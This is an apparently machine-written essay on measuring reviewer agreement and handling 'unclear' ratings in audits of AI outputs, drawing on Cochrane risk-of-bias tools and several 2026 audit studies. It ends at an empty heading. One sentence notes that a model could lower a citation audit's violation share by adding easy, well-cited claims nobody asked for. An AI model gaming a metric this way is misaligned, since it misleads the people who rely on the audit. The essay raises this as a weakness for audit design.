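Medical researchers have far more experience with an "unclear" judgement than anyone who audits AI systems. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical research, introduced a tool in 2008 for judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its results. Reviewers considered seven areas, or domains:

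- how the researchers generated the random sequence that assigned patients to treatments
- whether they concealed upcoming assignments from the people enrolling patients
- whether patients and staff knew who had received which treatment
- whether the people measuring the outcomes knew
- missing outcome data
- selective reporting of results
- any other source of bias

For each domain, they judged the risk of bias to be low, high or unclear. Cochrane's handbook defined "unclear" as "either lack of information or uncertainty over the potential for bias", so the label covered two different situations. If a trial report doesn't describe how the randomisation worked, the researchers might be able to supply the missing information. But a reviewer may also be uncertain about the effect of an unusual procedure that the report describes in full, and asking the researchers for more information won't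 resolve that.

Jørgensen, Paludan-Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias*, examined how reviews from 2014 had used the tool and found that 1,103 of 1,242 trials (89%) had at least one domain rated unclear. If each of seven domains were independently unclear only 27% of the time, the result would be the same 89%. Unclear ratings accumulate in the same way over a long chain of reasoning steps if one unclear step makes the whole chain unclear.

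This doubt limited how the judgements could be used. About 70% of the Cochrane reviews planned to use them to test how sensitive their conclusions were to biased trials, but only 19% did. In many cases, too few trials had a low risk of bias in every domain for the comparison.

Reviewers also disagreed about when to use the label. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues, 2014), pairs of reviewers reassessed 109 physical therapy trials without seeing Cochrane's judgements. The researchers compared each pair's consensus with Cochrane's overall rating for the trial. Kappa was 0.02, close to the agreement expected by chance.

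| Overall risk of bias | Cochrane's reviewers | External reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 3 |
| Unclear | 33 | 74 |
| High | 66 | 31 |

The largest source of disagreement was 45 trials that Cochrane's reviewers called high risk and the external reviewers called unclear. Neither group thought these trials were safe, but they differed over how strong a suspicion had to be to justify a high-risk rating. The tool left that threshold largely to the reviewers.

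The external reviewers agreed better among themselves, with a kappa of 0.55 for the overall rating. They had trained on ten other trials and written extra rules. For example, if a trial concealed its assignments in envelopes, they rated the domain unclear unless the report described the envelopes as numbered, opaque and sealed. Armijo-Olivo and colleagues think such rules probably improved agreement within the panel. The rules may also have reduced agreement with Cochrane's reviewers, who didn't have them. For concealment, kappa was 0.79 within the panel and 0.30 between the panel and Cochrane.

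Agreement varies widely in other comparisons. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* (2019) compared separate reviews' ratings of the same trials and found a kappa of 0.82 for allocation concealment but −0.04 for whether patients and staff knew the treatment.

Reviewers can still disagree when they have written definitions for each rating. *The Ergogenic Effect of Caffeine in Rodents* (2026), a review of 14 animal studies, used a related tool with a codebook that defined low, unclear and high risk in every domain. Two of its three reviewers agreed well with each other (kappa 0.74), but each had a kappa of only 0.10 with the third, who was consistently more lenient. Overall kappa was 0.26. The researchers report this low figure because the reviewers' ratings had been identical in two earlier attempts, which the researchers took as a sign of copying.

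### What replaced "unclear" in 2019

*RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) describes the revised tool. Among the reasons it gives for the revision are that unclear judgements were common, few trials were rated low risk, and studies had found only moderate reliability. The new judgements, "low risk of bias", "some concerns" and "high risk of bias", form a scale. The old labels did not, because a trial with missing information could be anywhere from excellent to terrible.

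Reviewers now start with a series of fairly factual questions instead of the judgement. They answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and an algorithm proposes a judgement from the answers. Reviewers can override it if they give a reason. "Yes" usually means firm evidence and "probably yes" means that the reviewer has made a judgement, but both have the same effect on the result.

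Reviewers may answer "no information" only when details are missing and it would be unreasonable to answer "probably yes" or "probably no". Sterne and colleagues give the example of a large trial run by an experienced unit and published in a journal with a strict word limit. If the article doesn't explain how the unit generated the random sequence, the reviewer should normally answer "probably yes" when asked whether the sequence was random. Missing information doesn't automatically count against a trial. A trial with sound randomisation can still be low risk when its report has no information about differences between the groups at the start.

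An evidence audit shouldn't copy this use of reputation. A trial reviewer is trying to infer what happened in a hospital, so the unit's reputation is relevant evidence, but a source's reputation can't make up for what a cited span leaves out.

Some papers published since the revision also still use the unclear category. *Efficacy and safety of duloxetine for osteoarthritis* (2026) uses the original tool, which includes it. *Combined Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation and Functional Electrical Stimulation for Upper Limbs* (2025) uses RoB 2 but lists its judgements as low, high and "unclear", a label the new tool doesn't have.

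The separation of factual questions from the verdict is worth copying. Before a reviewer can choose "unclear", the form could ask whether they could read the whole span, whether they understood the step, whether they had the necessary background, and whether the span had more than one reasonable reading. A "no" to the first question would send the item back to the organisers, a "no" to the second would move it to the "not understandable" category, and a "no" to the third would send it to another reviewer. The item would remain an unclear rating of support only if the span had more than one reasonable reading.

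The form could also ask which way the reviewer leans, as RoB 2 does with its "probably" answers. The main results would still report the rating as "unclear", but analysts could check how the results change if unclear items are counted by leaning, or if all of them are counted one way or the other. If Zhang and Wu's blind reviewer had recorded a leaning on the three unclear outputs, readers would know how many of the 50 items the two reviewers were inclined to agree on, somewhere between 44 and 47.

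## An audit of 207 memory records: high agreement, low alpha

Zhang and Wu's audit had only three unclear ratings, too few to show how strongly such ratings can affect alpha. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit with 23 unclear ratings and includes enough counts to recompute each alpha under a different rule. On one question in that audit, two reviewers agreed 88% of the time, but alpha was only 0.08.

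Each item pairs a query with a record that an AI agent could retrieve from its memory of earlier conversations. Although the items are not reasoning steps with cited spans, the calculations would be the same in an evidence audit, and few evidence audits publish counts this complete.

### Four questions about each record

A record can be relevant to a query even if the agent shouldn't use it. In an example from the study, a user asks which Lisbon date belongs in an out-of-office reply. An early record gives the departure date as March 7, but it is out of date because, according to a later one, the original March 14 flight is going ahead. The agent would have needed both records if the user had asked how the plans changed. Other records shouldn't be used because they belong to a different person or contain details that the user has told the agent to forget.

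Two PhD-level reviewers independently rated the same 207 pairs of queries and records. The pairs came in 20 packets, ten from each of two public benchmarks. Wang and colleagues had derived labels from the benchmarks' metadata but left them out of the packets. They locked both sets of ratings before comparing them, and calculated agreement without adjudication. The reviewers judged each record's relevance, its scope (whether it belongs to the right person), its lifecycle state (whether it is current, stale or superseded) and its prohibited status (whether the rules bar the agent from using it).

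| Question | Same label | Uncertain ratings | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 185 of 207 (89.4%) | 0 | 0.81 |
| Scope | 206 of 207 (99.5%) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Lifecycle state | 178 of 207 (86.0%) | 23 | 0.67 |
| Prohibited status | 183 of 207 (88.4%) | 0 | 0.08 |

The reviewers agreed on relevance only two more times than on prohibited status, but one alpha is above Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80 and the other is close to zero.

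### Where the 0.083 comes from

In all 24 disagreements about prohibited status, one reviewer chose "prohibited" and the other "allowed". Each disagreement counts twice among the 414 ratings, so the observed disagreement $D_o$ is 48/414, or 0.116. Since alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, the published value, 0.0829 before rounding, implies an expected disagreement $D_e$ of 0.126. Only one division of the 414 ratings produces that figure, with 28 of one label and 386 of the other:

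$$D_e = \frac{2 \cdot 28 \cdot 386}{414 \cdot 413} = 0.126$$

Wang and colleagues describe the prohibited label as sparse, so it must be the one with 28 ratings. The reviewers disagreed on 24 records, each of which contributes one prohibited rating. The other four ratings come from two records that both reviewers called prohibited. Both chose "allowed" for the remaining 181 records.

The same alpha can be calculated from the rare label, "prohibited", alone. Of the 28 "prohibited" ratings, 4 (14.3%) were on records that the other reviewer also marked "prohibited". If the second rating were instead drawn at random from the remaining 413, it would be "prohibited" 27 times out of 413, or 6.5%. The reviewers' agreement was therefore 7.7 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 93.5, which gives an alpha of 0.083. For "allowed", the corresponding figures are 93.8% and 93.2%, which give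 the same alpha. Nearly all of the 88% agreement comes from records that neither reviewer marked "prohibited".

Alpha can be high even when one label is rare. If scope also had two labels, its published alpha of about 0.98 is consistent only with 61 ratings of the rarer one, about 15% of the total. Both reviewers would have given that label to the same 30 records and disagreed on one other.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) offers a closer comparison. People answered yes to one of its yes-or-no questions in only 11.8% of cases. The published kappa of 0.411 implies that pairs agreed about 88% of the time, almost exactly as often as on prohibited status. But percent agreement doesn't show how often pairs agreed on the rare answer. When one person answered yes, a second did so about 48% of the time (also calculated), compared with 14% for "prohibited".

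Alpha is also unstable with so few cases of the rare label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes four studies with under 14% positive labels, where agreement was above 85% but alpha was below 0.45. It warns that one changed label among 100 texts can shift alpha dramatically. In the memory audit, one extra "prohibited" rating on a split pair would have raised alpha from 0.08 to 0.15, and one fewer on a pair that both reviewers had called prohibited would have lowered it to 0.01. For this reason, James's survey of agreement measures, *Counting on Consensus* (2026), recommends reporting confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues don't give one, but their counts imply a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.3 if the pairs are independent, and even 0.3 is far too low to rely on.

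### What the unreliable label did to the results

Wang and colleagues accept that their prohibited label is unreliable, and treat it as a record of the benchmarks' metadata rather than an independently confirmed fact. The published figures suggest this caution was necessary. One reviewer's ratings matched the metadata on 171 pairs and the other's on 151. The reviewers can't both match the metadata on a pair they rated differently, so they must have agreed with each other and differed from the metadata on at least 32 pairs. Both chose "allowed" on at least 30 of those. The metadata's definition of "prohibited" therefore appears to be much broader than either reviewer's.

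Wang and colleagues also calculated a combined "usable" label from each reviewer's ratings of relevance, scope and prohibited status. Its alpha was 0.94. The reviewers differed on this label for only six pairs, so at least 18 of their 24 disagreements about prohibition did not affect it. In those cases, the reviewer who allowed the record must have ruled it out on relevance or scope. The combined alpha alone would not have shown that agreement on one of its three components was close to chance.

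Wang and colleagues repeated their main comparison without the weak label, prohibited status, to see whether it affected their conclusions. They compared searching everyone's records with searching only the right person's. Among searches that found enough of the required records, restricting the search reduced the share that also retrieved at least one known violation from 52.8% to 39.6% with the label, and from 35.6% to 13.4% without it. Restricting the search helps either way, as Wang and colleagues emphasise, but the relative reduction is 62% without the label, compared with 25% with it.

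### Whether alpha is too harsh on rare labels

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990 how kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it affects alpha too. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. Both rate 118 of them positive, and they disagree on the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a coefficient nearly identical to alpha for two raters, is −0.03.

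Gwet's explanation starts with two raters who make independent errors and are equally accurate on both labels. How often they agree then depends only on their accuracy, but kappa also depends on prevalence. Applying Gwet's formulas to two reviewers who are each right 95% of the time gives the following, with the last column added:

| Items that are really unsupported | Agreement | Kappa | "Unsupported" ratings that are right |
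|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 95% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 16% |

Gwet regards the falling kappa as a defect because the reviewers are equally careful in every row. The last column supports the opposite view, that kappa should fall. When only 1% of items are unsupported, about five in six "unsupported" ratings are wrong, so someone who wants a list of bad citations can't use them.

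Gwet's alternative, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that reviewers can agree by chance only on items where at least one of them is guessing, and that they agree on half of those items. The estimated share of such items is $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of ratings with one of the labels. For prohibited status, $p$ is 28/414, so guessing affects about 25% of items and chance agreement is 12.6%. AC1 is (0.884 − 0.126)/(1 − 0.126), or 0.87.

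Alpha's calculation also contained the figure 0.126, but as the chance of *disagreement*. *Do Not Force Agreement* (Feng and Zhao, 2016) shows that, with two labels, AC1's chance agreement always equals one minus the chance agreement in Scott's pi. The same 28 "prohibited" ratings therefore imply that reviewers would agree by chance 87% of the time under alpha, but only 13% under AC1. As *Multi-Label Agreement* points out, each figure follows from a model of how people would have rated the items.

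AC1 also has a weakness, because its model treats one-sided ratings as a sign that reviewers were sure, when a reviewer who clicks "allowed" without reading produces them too. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models audit 105 chains of reasoning that an automatic checker had already accepted. The freely downloadable models accepted about 89–94% of the chains, and kappa for the two pairs was 0.04 and −0.01. Gupta and colleagues note that such lopsided acceptance depresses kappa. But another model rejected 34 of the same 105 chains, so the skew may have come from lenient auditors rather than a shortage of bad reasoning. No person checked the chains, so it is unclear which models were right.

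Kappa can even be exactly zero when agreement is high. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, reports a kappa of zero wherever one of two reviewers gave every item the dominant label. If one reviewer approves everything and the other approves 95%, they agree on 95% of items, which is also the agreement expected by chance. The paper treats the zero as an artefact and cites percent agreement and AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. That seems too generous, since such ratings don't show that the two people could find the same errors.

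Krippendorff used a similar argument in 2013 to defend low coefficients. In his example, two doctors test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease, and each finds one case, but in different people. They agree on 998 results, and alpha is −0.0005. Krippendorff considered a value of about zero entirely justified, because nobody should trust a doctor who treats patients based on such a test.

Gwet (2013), in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, objects that this argument changes the subject. In Gwet's view, an agreement coefficient should be high when people agree, and finding out whether a test detects a rare disease requires a different study. Gwet also reverses the example so that nearly everyone has the disease and each doctor finds one healthy person, again a different one. The doctors then correctly identify 998 patients, and alpha is still about zero. The reversed example is a weaker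 objection than it looks, because these doctors have shown no ability to recognise a healthy person, just as those in the first example showed no ability to recognise a sick one.

Krippendorff also made a more moderate argument in *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011), that ratings contain little information about reliability when they hardly vary. He proposed reporting alpha with two measures of that information, which are somewhat like the power of a statistical test. On this view, a low alpha can mean that the sample contained too few informative cases to judge the reviewers. Feng and Zhao reply that the paradox persists even when the ratings contain enough information by Krippendorff's criteria.

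### An experiment with known answers

Zhao, Feng and colleagues tried to settle the dispute with an experiment in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (2022). More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was longest. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which answers were right and could estimate how much agreement came from guessing. They assembled the judgements into 384 simulated sessions of 100 items each, varying the difficulty, the number of categories and how unevenly the right answers were spread across those categories.

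| Split between labels | "True" reliability | Percent agreement | AC1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 75–25 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 99–1 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

AC1 stayed close to the target throughout, while alpha was too low even with balanced labels and close to zero when labels were split 99–1. Percent agreement tracked differences between sessions best. Feng and Zhao wrote in 2016 that AC1's estimate of chance agreement rises strongly with the difficulty of the task, as it should, but in the new experiment the estimate was almost unrelated to difficulty.

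Zhao and Feng have long criticized alpha, so someone else should replicate the result. A more important limitation is that the experiment defines "true" reliability as the share of items on which people agreed without guessing, which is essentially the quantity AC1 tries to estimate. The experiment doesn't test Krippendorff's objection that people can score well on this quantity and still be useless at finding the rare cases.

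As in the LongForge audit, alpha is more useful than AC1 for detecting poor agreement on the rare label. AC1 for prohibited status is 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 for the rare yes-or-no question in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, even though when one rater there gave the rare answer, another matched it more than three times as often. According to *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, one reason is that AC1 is very close to plain percent agreement when all the agreement is on one label, so it adds little.

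But Gwet's calculations show that a low alpha doesn't prove the reviewers were careless. *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises checking agreement for each category separately. For prohibited status, the three counts (2, 24 and 181) are more informative than any coefficient. To find out whether reviewers can recognise a prohibited record, the researchers would need a sample with many more records that are likely to be prohibited.

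### Leaving out the uncertain ratings

The lifecycle question has a different problem in that its agreement and alpha figures in the table are based on different sets of pairs. The 23 uncertain ratings were on 23 different records, and each time the other reviewer chose "current". Wang and colleagues counted these pairs as disagreements in the 86.0% agreement figure but left them out of alpha. On the 184 pairs used for alpha, the reviewers agreed 178 times, or 96.7%.

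Because Krippendorff's method can't use a rating without a partner, the 23 uncertain ratings removed 46 of the 414.

The remaining 368 ratings include six disagreements, and the published alpha of 0.6703 fits only one set of label counts: 349, 16 and 3. The 349 must be "current", and the other two are "stale" and "superseded" in some order. The calculation is then

- $D_o$ = 12/368 = 0.033
- $D_e$ = 2(349 · 16 + 349 · 3 + 16 · 3)/(368 · 367) = 0.099
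- $\alpha$ = 1 − 0.0326/0.0989 = 0.67

Restoring the 23 pairs adds 23 "current" ratings and 23 "uncertain" ones, so the counts become 372, 16, 3 and 23. If "uncertain" is a category like any other, there are 29 disagreements:

- $D_o$ = 58/414 = 0.140
- $D_e$ = 2(372 · 16 + 372 · 3 + 372 · 23 + 16 · 3 + 16 · 23 + 3 · 23)/(414 · 413) = 0.188
- $\alpha$ = 1 − 0.1401/0.1884 = 0.26

The same ratings give an alpha of 0.67, just above the usual threshold for tentative conclusions, or 0.26, far below it.

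The first figure depends on an optimistic assumption about which label the reviewers would have chosen if "uncertain" had not been an option. We don't know which label they were leaning toward. If they had chosen "current" all 23 times, alpha would have been 0.67, the same as when the pairs are left out. If they had chosen the label with 16 ratings every time, alpha would have been 0.24.

Treating "uncertain" as a category also has a drawback, because it mixes doubt about how to use that label with disagreement about the records. It is clearer to calculate agreement on "uncertain" separately, as Ozturk and Aydiner propose for claims that reviewers can't assess. Here, alpha for "uncertain" versus all other ratings is −0.06, slightly worse than chance, possibly because one reviewer was far more cautious than the other. One reviewer's lifecycle ratings matched the metadata on 196 pairs and the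 other's on 174, a gap consistent with one reviewer having given nearly all the "uncertain" ratings.

In *An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions*, raters decided whether a drug reaction was avoidable, possibly avoidable or not avoidable, or marked it "unassessable". The researchers called it "extreme disagreement" when one rater marked a case unassessable and another gave any definite answer. They estimated agreement with and without such cases, treating them as missing for alpha. An auditor who reported only the estimate without them would leave out the disagreements that these researchers considered most serious.

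### Two unclear rates from one audit

For lifecycle, 23 of 414 ratings were unclear, or 5.6%. The rate by item is 11.1% (23 of 207) if we count items that at least one reviewer rated unclear, and zero if we count only those that both did. Pooling all four questions gives 1.4% (23 of 1,656 ratings), which makes a problem with one question look negligible.

The first two rates differ by a factor of two because the reviewers never chose "uncertain" for the same record. If they had always chosen it for the same records, the rates would have been equal. The gap can be wider with more reviewers. If five people each mark a different 5% of the items as unclear, the rate is 5% by rating and 25% by item. An item rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of reviewers, and the rate by rating is safer for comparing audits with different numbers of reviewers.

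### Worst-case bounds

An audit also has to decide what unclear items do to its main result. For the records in their retrieval experiments, Wang and colleagues avoid guessing by giving a range. If a search returns $N$ records, of which $c$ are known violations and $h$ are unresolved, the true share of violations must lie between

$$\frac{c}{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c+h}{N}$$

The lower end is the violation rate if every unresolved record is acceptable, and the upper end is the rate if every one is a violation. The width of the range is $h/N$, the share of records that are unresolved, so the range narrows only when a larger share is resolved. A larger sample doesn't by itself narrow it, as it would a confidence interval.

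When Wang and colleagues searched everyone's records, the average range was 18.7% to 19.5%. Restricting the search to the right person lowered it to 11.8% to 12.6%. Both ranges are narrow because the metadata settled over 99% of cases. When they hid 20% of the judgements, the ranges widened to 15.0–36.4% and 9.5–30.2%, respectively. These ranges overlap, so the bounds alone no longer show which search is better.

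An older measure in the same study shows how much the result can depend on how unresolved records are counted. Under this measure, a record was unusable if it was irrelevant or broke a rule, and relevance was often unresolved. Among records with a known status, the restricted search was clearly better, with 34.8% unusable compared with 57.5% in the unrestricted search. If every unresolved record is counted as unusable, the restricted search was very slightly worse, with 77.8% compared with 77.0%.

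Wang and colleagues point out another weakness of the upper bound. Because it is a share, a search can lower it by returning extra records that are allowed but useless. Their paper therefore also reports the number of known violations and whether there were any, since extra records can't reduce either figure. A model could lower the share in a citation audit the same way, by adding easy, well-cited claims that nobody asked for.

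### Two systems that change places

The ranking can reverse with far fewer unclear items. In an invented audit, reviewers rate 100 citations from each of two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 70 | 74 |
| Unsupported | 20 | 26 |
| Unclear | 10 | 0 |
| Support rate without unclear items | 77.8% (70 of 90) | 74.0% |
| Support rate with unclear items as unsupported | 70.0% | 74.0% |
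| Range for the unsupported rate | 20–30% | 26% |

System A ranks first if the auditors drop the unclear items, but B ranks first if they count them as unsupported. Dropping them amounts to assuming that about eight of A's ten unclear citations are good, the same rate as among the other 90. Counting them as unsupported amounts to assuming that none are. B's unsupported rate lies within the range of possible rates for A, so the ratings alone don't establish either ranking. Auditing 10,000 citations from each system wouldn't settle it if the proportions of ratings stayed the same.

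The fairer rule depends on why the reviewers couldn't decide. Auditors should choose a rule before they see the ratings, because choosing one afterwards would also mean choosing the winner. They should also publish all three counts so that readers can apply the other rule. Here, A has the higher support rate if at least five of its ten unclear citations are supported, so having another reviewer rate those ten could settle the order for these 200 citations.

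## A clinician's review of 70 items: what could not be hidden

An additional rating is most useful when the rater doesn't know the verdict being tested. But sometimes the verdict is part of the item, and hiding it would leave the rater with nothing to judge. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* when a doctor checked their work on AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note.

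Fox and colleagues studied omissions, meaning facts that came up in the consultation but are missing from the note. They made each test note by removing one known fact from a complete note. They also built a checker that lists the facts in the transcript, grades how serious omitting each one would be, and looks for each in the note. Models did nearly all the work at every stage, so the researchers asked a physician to review samples of it.

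### Eight sections in 58 minutes

The physician answered all 70 items in one session on 14 August 2026, taking 58 minutes of a planned 75. The sections that asked for a yes-or-no verdict also offered a "?" for items the physician couldn't judge. Fox and colleagues counted each "?" as an abstention and never replaced it with a likely answer.

| What the physician judged | Items | What the organisers hid | Result |
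|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a cited quote supports an extracted fact | 10 | Nothing | 10 yes |
| Whether a flagged defect in a note was real and the repair fixed it | 8 | Nothing | 8 yes |
| Whether a panel of models was right to reject a test note | 6 | Nothing | 6 yes |
| Whether an omission that a panel had refused to count was real | 10 | Another model's view of why the panel refused it | 8 no, 2 abstentions |
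| How serious it would be to lose a fact | 20 | The models' grade, and whether they had disagreed | 14 matched the models |
| Whether a fact is in the note, where two checkers disagreed | 10 | Each checker's verdict, and whether the note had been edited | 10 matched the new checker |
| How realistic or faithful some study material was, from 1 to 5 | 3 | Nothing | 5, 5, 5 |
| Open questions about method | 3 | Not applicable | Written answers |

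### Endorsement and measurement

Fox and colleagues call a "yes" an *endorsement*, meaning that "a clinician checked and did not object", if the item had to show the verdict being audited. They call a rating a *measurement* if the clinician could give it without seeing the verdict.

The section on quotes closely resembles a citation audit. Each item showed a fact that the checker had extracted from a consultation and the quote it had cited as evidence. The clinician needed to see both to judge whether the quote supported the fact, so the review could not hide that the checker had matched them.

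Each item in the section on disagreements used a note on which the new checker and the best ordinary model judge had reached opposite conclusions. The physician only had to say whether a particular fact was in the note, which doesn't require knowing either conclusion. The physician's answer matched the new checker's all ten times. Going by the published case descriptions, the checker had marked the fact missing in seven notes and present in three, so giving the same answer every time would have matched it on seven items at most. In the section on quotes, answering "yes" every time was enough for a perfect score.

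Even with the verdicts hidden, the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the question covered one fact at a time, which is how the new checker works. The ordinary judge scores the note as a whole, and in two cases it may have been reacting to a different defect that the item didn't show. Fox and colleagues also report a result of eight out of eight with those two cases excluded.

### What this means for cited spans

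Reviewers who see a step beside the span that the model chose for it can still reject the pair, and in the audit of 384 claims and spans the final human labels rejected half the pairs. It therefore seems too pessimistic to apply the distinction strictly, which would turn every audit of a model's citations into an endorsement because each item shows the model's choice.

All ten quotes had already passed the checker's own stage for removing unsupported facts. The perfect score may well mean that the quotes were good, but it isn't evidence that the physician would have noticed a bad one.

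Planted mismatches, such as the claim about Scotland beside the sentence about the mould, would help here too. Reviewers who know that the packet contains such pairs can no longer assume that a model cited each sentence as support for its claim. The planted pairs must stay out of the support rate because no model produced them.

A small change to the form can turn other endorsements into measurements. To check a repair, the organisers could show the old and new versions in random order and ask which is better. The same comparison would work for a system that replaces weak citations with stronger ones.

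Blinding is easier when an audit tests a model judge. The reviewer doesn't need the judge's verdict to decide whether a span supports a step, so the organisers can always hide it. One packet can therefore produce both an endorsement of the model that wrote the citations and a measurement of the judge that scored them. The audit report should label each rate as one or the other.

### Two abstentions caused by the packet

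Both abstentions came from the section on refused omissions. In eight of its ten items, the physician saw only the part of the note that covered the disputed point. The physician explained one abstention with the comment "think i would need to see more of the note to judge really".

An excerpt can show that a fact is missing from one paragraph, but the fact may be in another. Both abstentions were on omissions that the panel had refused, and the other model's explanation for those refusals was that the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The review included only three items of this type, so it could barely test that explanation. The model had given the same explanation for a quarter of the refusals in a larger sample of 40 refused omissions.

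The missing text also weakens the eight answers the physician gave. A "no" meant that the fact didn't need to be in the note, because the physician often couldn't check whether it was there. Fox and colleagues report 0 real omissions out of 10 items (95% interval up to 27.8%), and 0 out of the 8 answered items (interval up to 32.4%). They attribute both abstentions to the packet, and they printed the whole note in later reviews.

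### One physician and small sections

The physician was an author of the study and had designed the instruments under review. Nobody else rated these 70 items, and the physician rated each only once, so the study could not measure agreement between doctors or the consistency of the physician's own ratings.

Fox and colleagues report that the sections had 6 to 20 items each, except for two with three. Even a perfect score on so few items leaves the true rate quite uncertain. When all $n$ answers are favourable, the lower end of the usual 95% interval (Wilson's) is $n/(n + 3.84)$, which is 72% for ten items and 61% for six. Raising it to 90% takes 35 favourable answers out of 35. The scores therefore rule out a stage that fails half the time, but not one that fails on one item in five.

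### The same physician before and after seeing the grade

Three days later, the physician, working blind, graded another 24 facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. The checker flags a note if a fact it has graded critical is missing, and ten of the 24 facts had triggered this rule. The physician graded one of those ten as critical.

The physician and the checker had disagreed on 15 facts across the whole set. Fox and colleagues then showed the physician the checker's grade and reasons for each one. The physician changed five grades, all to critical and all among the ten facts that had set off the rule. The two now agreed on six of those ten facts, up from one.

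This is the most direct evidence in these audits of what happens when a reviewer sees the verdict, but it has two possible explanations. The physician may have deferred to the checker, or the checker's reasons may have pointed out something important. The blind session lasted less than eight minutes, or about 20 seconds per fact, although each item included the full transcript. One fact the physician had graded peripheral was a cough. The same consultation included findings in the patient's calf, which together with the cough could indicate a blood clot in the lung.

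Fox and colleagues favour the second explanation, and the cough supports it. The physician also kept 10 of the 15 original grades, a far higher share than the 15–17% among the experts whom Hwang and colleagues showed a judge's answer. But the design favoured the checker, because the physician reconsidered only the 15 facts on which they disagreed, so agreement couldn't fall. A second blind look at all 24 facts, with more time, would have shown how many grades the physician would have changed without help.

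The paper reports both results, with the blind one first. An audit that lets reviewers reconsider should do the same and use the blind ratings for its main figure.

### An independent clinician and a fresh sample

A companion study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), used a clinician reviewer who wasn't an author and had no other involvement. Models proposed thousands of possible errors in notes from three commercial scribes. A panel of two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. The panel upheld 618. The physician author had already reviewed 30 items, some upheld and some rejected.

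The independent clinician received 16 new items, 12 that the panel had upheld and 4 that it had refused. The questions were identical to the physician's so that differences in wording could not cause disagreement. Each item came with the full note and transcript. The program that produced the packet stopped with an error if it found a product name, an item's identifier or any word that revealed an item's status. It also compared the items' hidden formatting code, because a difference there could have distinguished the upheld items from the refused ones.

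The clinician judged all 12 upheld errors to be genuine (95% interval 76% to 100%), as well as all four refused errors.

The refused items were errors that the panel had rated highly important but refused under its strict rules. They weren't deliberately false, and a sensible doctor could accept them, so they were a poor test for a reviewer who accepts everything. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that neither this review nor the physician's can distinguish accurate findings from clinicians who tend to accept what they are asked to check. The physician had called 29 of 30 items "genuine", and the clinician called 16 of 16 "genuine". Including a few errors copied from a different patient's note would have helped to separate the two explanations.

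The physician's answers also varied with the packet. In the 70-item review, where a whole section consisted of refused omissions, the physician called none of them real. In the later review, where nine refused errors were mixed with upheld ones and not labeled, the physician called all nine real. The surrounding items may influence a reviewer, but the two sets also differed in other ways. In the later review, the nine were all errors that the panel considered important, the question was worded differently, and the physician could see the whole note.

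Fox and colleagues gave the clinician new items so that people would have checked 33 of the findings instead of 21. As a result, nobody can calculate how well the two doctors agree. They argue that a dozen shared items would not have helped, because kappa is undefined, zero or negative when both doctors say "genuine" to almost everything.

### Reviewers who could see which models had failed

Model reviewers also need blinding. In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark of questions about Mexican financial regulation. For 135 questions, a search had returned passages that looked relevant. The agents found that for 35 of these questions, the passages lacked some or all of the facts in the reference answer.

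The agents' files also contained the tested models' answers and the judges' verdicts, so an agent could see that a model had failed before deciding whether the evidence was to blame. Two models had failed the same 16 questions, and the agents attributed none of these failures to the models. They blamed missing evidence for 13, an outdated reference answer for one and badly constructed questions for two. Removing the faulty questions raised both models' scores from 85.9% to 100%.

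The agents may have been right. Other agents tried to refute 37 of the findings and overturned none, and a program confirmed that every supporting quote appeared in the passages. But a finding that the evidence is absent has no supporting quote to check. Hu and colleagues call a blind repeat of the audit "the clean fix" and say they didn't run it. It would have taken fairly little work, since the main change would be to delete the answers and verdicts from the files.

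Human review did little to fill the gap. A planned blind review by a former regulator never took place. One coauthor rated 40 model answers against the reference answers without seeing the models' names or the judges' verdicts, and the ratings in the file he returned matched those verdicts on 34. He later turned out to have skipped three items, although the file contained a definite rating for each. Nobody could establish where those ratings came from, so Hu and colleagues withdrew the agreement figure. The coauthor also reported struggling to understand many of the questions.

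This exercise had better blinding than the agents' audit but produced no usable result. A rating form needs a separate code for skipped items, and a short trial with deliberate skips would show whether the software preserves that code.

The coauthor later gave explanations for three other answers that the file recorded as correct but he now considered wrong. Hu and colleagues left the original file unchanged, partly because they couldn't establish whether he had seen the judges' verdicts by then. Adding new items after the reviewers or organisers have seen the results creates a similar problem, because they can stop when they like the total. The physician's review in the companion study stopped early, after 30 of a planned 45 items. Those 30 are still a random sample because the order was random, provided nobody had looked at the results before deciding to stop.

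### Shuffled rows and a hidden key

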